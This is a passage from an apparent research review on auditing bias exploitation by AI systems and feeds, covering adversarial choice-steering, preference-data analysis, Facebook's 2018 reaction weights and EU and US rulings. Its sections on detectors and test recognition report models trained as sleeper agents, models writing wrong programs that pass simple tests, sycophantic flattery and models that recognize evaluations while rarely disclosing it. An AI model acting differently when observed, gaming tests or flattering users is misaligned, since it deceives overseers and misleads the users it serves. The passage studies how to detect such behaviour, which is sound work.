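Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary using a neural network that imitated people. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses such a network to detect the adversary. It studies the same kinds of game: the choice between two options and the key-pressing task.

Their network has only four internal units, few enough for researchers to see how each event moves the player's preference. *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Ji-An et al., 2024) had applied similar small networks to human choice. If a player repeatedly clicks on one option and gets nothing, the modeled preference shifts each time until it settles at a stable value, called a fixed point. Each kind of event has its own fixed points, which together describe how the player responds to wins and losses.

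The fixed point for an unrewarded click on one option rose from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 when the adversary controlled the rewards. Read as log-odds, these values mean that the probability of a particular choice settles at 44% and 75%, respectively. Chance alone would produce such a shift less than once in a thousand times. In the key-pressing game, the fixed point for holding back also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, and the one for pressing split into several unstable points.

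George and colleagues say in one abstract that the adversary reshapes the "entire attractor landscape" of people's decisions, and in another that it targets specific parts of that landscape. Their figures fit the narrower description, because the response to rewarded clicks in the two-option game did not change significantly. That result is consistent with the partial reinforcement that Dezfouli and colleagues saw their adversary use.

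The proposed audit fits a small network to each user's record of choices and rewards, calculates the fixed point for unrewarded clicks, and flags users who drift outside the range found in natural play. George and colleagues also report that a player's fixed point before any manipulation predicts the player's susceptibility (correlation −0.60). The 36% of players who resisted started out nearly indifferent between the options. If this holds up, platforms could use the measure to protect the most susceptible people or to target them.

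That prediction is uncertain because the slope relating the starting point to susceptibility was −0.86, and measurement error alone pulls the slope towards −1 when researchers compare a change with its own starting value. A test on new players that measured the starting point and the change separately would be more convincing.

The audit also needs data on people who were not being steered, which is hard to find on a platform that has always ranked its posts. A flag shows that someone responds unusually to missing rewards, but not that anyone intended this or that the person was worse off for it. In a feed with thousands of different posts, it is also unclear which clicks count as unrewarded.

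### Describing in words what raters reward

Most studies of preference data test for a trait that someone already suspected, such as length or flattery. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for traits without a predefined list.

1. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few ingredients, then learns 32 recurring differences. On average, four of them are active in any one pair.
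2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a difference is strong and describes it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the phrase to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that do not fit.
3. A regression estimates how much more often raters choose an answer with each feature, holding length constant.

Across seven datasets, these few features captured about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. In one dataset, some raters had written down their reasons, and 60% of those reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

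On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. Many of the refusals were justified, and voters overwhelmingly preferred the unsafe alternative. In hh-rlhf, expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, which fits the dislike of hedging that Zhou and colleagues found.

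The method can also uncover shortcuts that no one would have thought to look for. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model might still learn to penalize the subject everywhere, even where it is relevant.

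To test one finding, researchers reversed the votes in up to 1,000 Arena comparisons where people had chosen unsafe content over a refusal, then trained a reward model on the changed data. The model's accuracy on a standard safety test, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other areas.

An earlier tool, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), also turns preference data into written principles that people can inspect for biases. Movva and colleagues report that their method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as this tool, which missed the Arena voters' dislike of refusals.

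The method looks only at how the answers differ, which explains both its strengths and its gaps. Embeddings probably do not capture correctness, so Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, and the method would not catch a wrong answer that looks right. It may also miss sycophancy, which depends on what the user said. If both answers in every pair flatter the user equally, the data cannot show a preference about flattery. Finding a preference, such as the one for lists, also does not show that it is a bias.

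### Auditing the state of the raters

The same rater may judge answers differently after eight hours of disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and postpone practical advice. A model trained on these preferences could learn this style and use it with people in distress.

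Strain that affects only some raters could still bias a large dataset. Suppose that strained raters make 20% of the comparisons and choose the comforting answer 65% of the time instead of the usual 50%. The overall rate is then 53%, and collecting more comparisons under the same conditions will not bring it back to 50%. A reward model that fits this rate scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher than its rival. With β = 5 in the RLHF formula, that difference multiplies the comforting answer's odds by about 1.8, so an answer that would have appeared half the time against its rival appears about 65% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

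Companies often check quality by seeing whether raters agree, but raters under the same strain may drift together in their judgements. Testing the reward model on more comparisons from the same raters would not reveal this drift either. Shared conditions also make the drift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of just 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

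A direct audit would track each rater's choices as exposure to distressing material builds up, but only companies and their contractors hold the necessary records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that outsiders instead examine models' answers to 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline cases where a model might either refuse or offer support. Software would measure how early each answer validates the user and how much of the answer is validation compared with questions and practical help. Ordinary training for warmth should raise these measures on every kind of prompt, whereas strain among raters should raise them mainly when the user is in distress.

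This proposal has no results yet. The planned pilot compares three stages of Tulu 3, an open model, and would test only whether the measurements work. GPT-4o wrote some of Tulu's example answers and judged some of its comparisons, so any pattern might come from GPT-4o rather than from tired human raters. A pattern might also arise because a company wants its chatbot to comfort people in distress. Most public evidence of strain is about content moderators, and little is about people who compare chatbot answers.

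### Detectors that missed the behaviour

Wen and colleagues adapted a probe meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The probe is built from two short exchanges in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI. It answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activity for one exchange from the activity for the other gives a direction inside the model, and the probe measures how far the activity for a new program lies along that direction.

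The probe had earlier been tested on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. Given one flawed and one sound program, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues added a small neural network to strengthen the probe, tried many settings and reported the best result, but the probe still did little better than guessing on their own programming model.

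A probe's success on planted deception is weak evidence that it will catch deception a model learns in training. A planted trigger probably switches the model between two modes, and its internal activity differs clearly between them. A model that has gradually come to write programs that pass easy tests may have no separate mode for misleading people.

Standard benchmarks missed the manipulation that Williams and colleagues had produced in their models. The trained models' scores on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, even when all the users in training rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% of the therapy users did so, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The benchmark prompts did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Even a test that sampled the therapy users at random would barely have detected it, because mistreating every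 user in the 2% would change the score by only two percentage points.

Language models acting as judges were better at detecting harm when it was obvious, as in the therapy and politics conversations. They often missed it in the booking and advice conversations. This method works only with conversations like those in the model's training, which usually only the developer has.

A/B tests often miss exploitation because they count the exploited reaction as success, as they did for the flattering version of GPT-4o and Credit Karma's "preapproved" offers. A test can reveal exploitation only if it also measures something the system was not optimizing, such as refunds, factual accuracy or whether people approve of their choice a month later.

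### Models that recognize tests

Anyone who tests a model by giving it prompts assumes that it will treat real users the same way, and that assumption has become harder to defend. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. What a model writes is therefore a poor guide to whether it has noticed a test.

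To check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, Anthropic now has an investigator review each test conversation using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores whether that recognition influenced a substantive choice. In November 2026, the company reported that it did so in 43% of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

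If a model can tell when it is being tested, comparisons of its sycophancy before and after training could be misleading. Suppose a model flatters 30% of real users and unrecognized testers, but only 5% of the testers it recognizes. If it recognizes 40% of tests, its measured rate is 20%. If a later version recognizes 80%, the measured rate falls to 10%, although real users get as much flattery as before. These figures are hypothetical and don't show that any model hides flattery this way. Records of real conversations are less exposed to the problem, which is one reason to use them alongside benchmarks.

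### Who can get the data

Browser extensions, custom feeds on Bluesky and open models such as Tulu 3 let outsiders make some of these comparisons without a company's help. None of these gives access to the experiments a large company runs on its own users. Researchers who work with the company can see much more, but they depend on it for data and permission.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers vetted by a national regulator a legal right of access to data from large platforms and search engines. It covers services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include serious harm to mental well-being. Detailed rules took effect in October 2025, and their examples of data researchers may request include recommendation data and A/B test results.

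Access to A/B test results could show which versions a company tried and what it measured, evidence that is missing from almost every public case of a dark pattern. But a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The right of access also covers only designated services, so a small companion app can fall outside it. And existing records cannot replace an experiment the company never ran, such as training a version without the thumbs-up reward.

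### How the methods compare

The table sets each method against the four tests for a case of learned exploitation.

| Method | Does the tactic grow with optimization? | Was it learned, not specified? | Does it work through a bias? | Does it affect real people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed against chronological feed | Only if researchers vary the ranking | Only with access to the formula | Only with a survey or similar measure | Yes, at least what they see |
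| Model before and after optimization | Yes | Yes, if instructions and rewards are open | Not by itself | Only if people judge the answers |
| Later endorsement | Only if repeated across versions | No | Partly, but it misses people who remain deceived | Yes |
| Accuracy against known answers | Only if repeated across versions | No | Strong evidence if approval rises as accuracy falls | Yes |
| Paired answers and a reward model | Predicts it | Shows an incentive only | Only if people judge the same pairs | No |
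| Simulated users | Yes | Yes | Only as far as the simulation is realistic | No |
| Classifiers over real conversations | Only with comparable versions | No | Partly | Yes, as far as the transcript shows |
| Small networks fitted to choices (George and colleagues) | Not by itself | No | Partly, through changed responses to missing rewards | Yes, in laboratory games |
| Descriptions of preference data (Movva and colleagues) | No | Shows an incentive only | Suggests candidates | Shows raters' choices, not harm |
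| Rater-state audit (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk) | Planned, across training stages | Only with raters' records | Only with raters' records | Not in the planned pilot |

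## How much of the exploitation is emergent and how much is designed

No published survey, review or incident database seems to sort cases of exploited biases by origin. Researchers have counted dark patterns on websites and flattery in chatbot answers, but without recording whether a person chose the tactic or an optimizer found it. The best substitute is to judge the origin of each known case separately.

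### The known cases by origin

The confidence ratings in this table apply only to judgements about whether a tactic is emergent or designed. Some of the tactics may not exploit a bias. A negative headline, for example, can be accurate.

| Case | Most likely origin | Confidence | Evidence that would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to use guilt and fear (Google DeepMind) | Designed | High | None likely, since researchers wrote the instructions |
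| Amazon Prime's difficult cancellation process | Designed, then kept | Fairly high | Records showing that a test picked the pages |
| Upworthy's negative headlines | Selected | Fairly high | Signs that editors often overrode the tests |
| Credit Karma's "preapproved" offers | Selected from labels that staff wrote | Medium | All the versions tested, and the reasons for writing them |
| Rigged games and altered explanations (Dezfouli and colleagues; Li and Yin) | Learned for a steering aim | High | None likely, since researchers set the objective |
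| Invented details in sales pitches and posts (El and Zou) | Learned for a steering aim | Medium | The same rise in a model trained on random choices |
| Meta's AdLlama | Learned for a steering aim, if it exploits anyone | Low | Counts of false claims before and after training |
| Encouragement of harmful wishes (Williams and colleagues) | Emergent, with simulated users | High | The same behaviour after training on shuffled ratings |
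| Wrong programs that pass simple tests (Wen and colleagues) | Emergent | Fairly high | No effect when the model sees every problem in full |
| Outrage in engagement-ranked feeds | Emergent, then kept | Medium | Company tests that change one weight at a time |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Emergent, then selected | Medium | The same update without the thumbs-up reward |
| Sycophancy in chatbots generally | Inherited, then amplified | Medium | Rates before and after preference training on ordinary requests |
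| Dark patterns in pages written by language models | Inherited | Medium | A jump in the rate after preference training |
| Companion apps' replies to goodbyes | Inherited | Low | The apps' instructions and training signals |

Confidence is highest where researchers ran the training or wrote the instructions. No emergent case in a commercial product is rated above medium confidence, because the company holds the records that would show whether the exploitation was designed. The number of rows for each origin is therefore a poor measure of how common that origin is.

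### Why these cases do not give a rate

Selective publication could make exploitation look more common than it is. Suppose researchers test 100 systems and 10 have learned to exploit a bias. If 80% of the positive results are published but only 20% of the null results are, the literature will contain 8 positive results and 18 null ones, a rate of 31%, which is about three times the true rate. These figures are invented, but null results on this subject are scarce, and most of them appear in papers with a more striking main finding. One example is the test in which Anthropic's preference model neither favoured nor discouraged risky replies.

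Selective publication probably also distorts the apparent split between designed and emergent exploitation. A manager who chooses a tactic may leave emails that a regulator can demand, so legal cases tend to reveal designed tactics. Academic researchers have more reason to write about emergent behaviour because it is more surprising. Companies could correct both distortions, but they have little incentive to publish training runs that went wrong, and uneventful runs don't seem worth writing up.

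The rates that studies do report have different denominators. *DarkBench* found dark patterns in 48% of answers to prompts designed to provoke them. The study of false beliefs counted ordinary Claude conversations, the companion audit counted apps and simulated goodbyes, and Mathur and colleagues counted shopping sites.

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they measure shares of different things, such as prompts and apps. Converting the rate for prompts into a rate for conversations requires knowing how often real users write prompts like those in *DarkBench*. If one conversation in 500 contained such a prompt, the 48% rate for prompts would become about 0.1% of conversations, but nobody has measured that frequency. A count of apps gives a tiny app the same weight as one with millions of users. To calculate separate rates for emergent and designed exploitation, researchers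 would need a list of systems that companies had optimized on human reactions, including those in which nothing went wrong, and the training history of each.

### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

The best-documented commercial case, Facebook's feed, has more than one origin. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents. They show how the company set the weights in its feed, what its staff then noticed and how long the company took to respond.

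Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the company also had a less publicised motive, to reverse the decline.

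The new score was called "meaningful social interactions". A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. A multiplier then adjusted the points for how close the people were, and it was 0.3 for strangers.

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that staff put the first version together in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would then post. The weights therefore probably reflected what kept people posting as well as what they valued. For instance, many respondents cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare counted five times as much as a like.

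An example with invented counts shows how the formula could favour arguments. A holiday photograph that gets 100 likes scores 100. A political insult that gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 substantial comments scores 220, including 150 from the comments. If all the interactions with the insult came from strangers, it would score only 66, so the formula did give less weight to arguments between strangers.

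Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook introduced the weight on emoji reactions in 2017, slightly before the new score, while telling the news site Mashable that reactions counted just "a little more than likes". Nieman Lab (2021) describes a screenshot in which an employee asks whether the weight will fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones.

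### What Facebook's staff found

In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had gotten worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to produce them. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year, so he had his own reasons to object. But a Facebook memo that November supported part of his complaint. Links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and the same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a shocking story may attract both.

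Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had also adapted to the change in its algorithm. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks, but the admission is also unflattering, which makes it more believable.

In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts, misinformation and low-quality news. Reason (2021) objects that press coverage played down the other reactions, even though the formula also rewarded "love", which people clicked about 25 times as often. The objection has some merit. Applying the original weights to the weekly counts in a 2020 document gives angry reactions only about 2% of the points from likes, "love" and anger combined. But the points from anger went disproportionately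 to the posts that worried the data scientists, and comments, which earned far more points, could be just as hostile.

The feed's tendency to promote provocative posts was emergent, because the company wanted more interaction and nobody had asked for anger specifically. But people designed the feed's weights, and some publishers and political parties deliberately wrote harsher posts because they could see that the feed promoted them.

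It is less clear how much of this exploited a bias. The surveys suggest that people reacted to posts they did not value, which fits the idea of an impulse overriding judgement. But part of the problem was that Facebook misread a signal. Zuckerberg had publicly encouraged people to use the angry reaction for posts they disliked, although clicking it led Facebook to show more posts of that kind.

### How the angry reaction lost its weight

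In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four. In July 2019, staff circulated a proposal to cut several reactions further, to one like or zero. Some employees defended anger as a core human emotion, or argued that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on it. The company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute, and an employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by declining to treat emotions differently. The idea came up again later that year and failed again.

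In 2020, after further research showed that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, the company lowered the weight of all the reactions to one and a half likes. That September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Metz quotes a planning document from July in which staff consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

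Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This is the best evidence that the weight had been causing harm, though Facebook also adjusted other signals in the same period. For example, it stopped counting one-character comments.

Facebook's formula also favoured posts likely to be shared or commented on further down a chain of reshares. Reducing this boost in early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led work on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test this but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score.

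### When a side effect becomes a choice

An unintended effect becomes a choice once the people in charge know about it, have a workable way to reduce it, and leave the effect in place anyway. In 2017 Facebook had only an employee's suspicion that the reaction weights would cause trouble. By late 2019 it had data on angry reactions and a specific proposal, so keeping the weight was a choice. The choice on reshares was clearer, because the company already had test results and Zuckerberg named the score he was unwilling to lower.

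The second condition matters because some remedies fail. Facebook tried to halve the scores of posts it considered harmful, which was enough to demote an average post with a score of a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion, so a post could still top the feed with half its score, an outcome nobody seems to have chosen.

Some remedies also reduce use of a platform too much. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal presentation from May 2018 in which Facebook noted that use dropped immediately wherever it switched ranking off. A company might reasonably refuse to give up ranking altogether and still have no good excuse for keeping one harmful weight. Removing the weight on anger did not measurably reduce activity on Facebook, but managers could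 not have been sure of that in 2019.

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, called the claim that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research "just plain false". He argued that some proposed fixes have worse trade-offs than the problems they address, and that the newspaper had quoted selectively. A Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions in society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

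The point about selection is reasonable, because a company of that size produces many warnings and journalists naturally quote the ones that came true. But Clegg does not mention the weights in his reply, and besides the ignored warnings, the documents contain the company's own measurements, a proposed remedy and a reason for rejecting it.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Training may have made GPT-4o more flattering without anyone intending it, but OpenAI released the HH version after its staff had objected to the flattery. A useful record of a case would therefore include both how the tactic arose and what the company did after finding out about it.

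### What courts and regulators have found

If responsibility depended only on knowledge, a company could avoid it by not checking what its systems do. The EU's Digital Services Act partly prevents this by requiring large platforms to assess the risks their services create, whatever the origin of those risks.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). In July, it preliminarily found that Meta had disregarded information about night-time use of Instagram and Facebook, and about how optimizing formats such as reels could lead to excessive use (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*).

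In both cases, people designed infinite scroll and autoplay, while the recommenders learned from users' behaviour what to show next. The Commission wants Meta to switch off those two features by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", but it does not estimate how much each contributes to compulsive use. *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, 2026) reports a further finding against TikTok in November about the recommendation algorithm itself, which the Commission thinks may expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content.

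TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and told Gizmodo that the February ones were "categorically false and entirely meritless". The February and July findings are preliminary, so both companies can still contest them. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the case against Meta as contestable and the announcement as partly symbolic.

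An American court has gone further and held Meta and YouTube liable for designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found on 25 March 2026 that the companies had harmed a child, a day after a verdict in a New Mexico case. The plaintiff, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. In June the judge upheld the verdict and the award, which Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts at $6 million.

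In July, Meta appealed the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Even if the verdict survives, it will not settle how much of the harm was designed in the narrow sense. A company can "design" an addictive service by building a page that scrolls endlessly, or by training a recommender to increase viewing time and letting it learn what keeps people watching.

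Amazon settled the FTC's Prime case for $2.5 billion in 2025, so no jury decided whether its executives had knowingly kept the disputed pages for the sake of sales.

Families have also sued the makers of companion chatbots. Evidence from those cases could help show why the apps discourage users from leaving, if it includes the instructions the companies gave their chatbots and the training signals they used.
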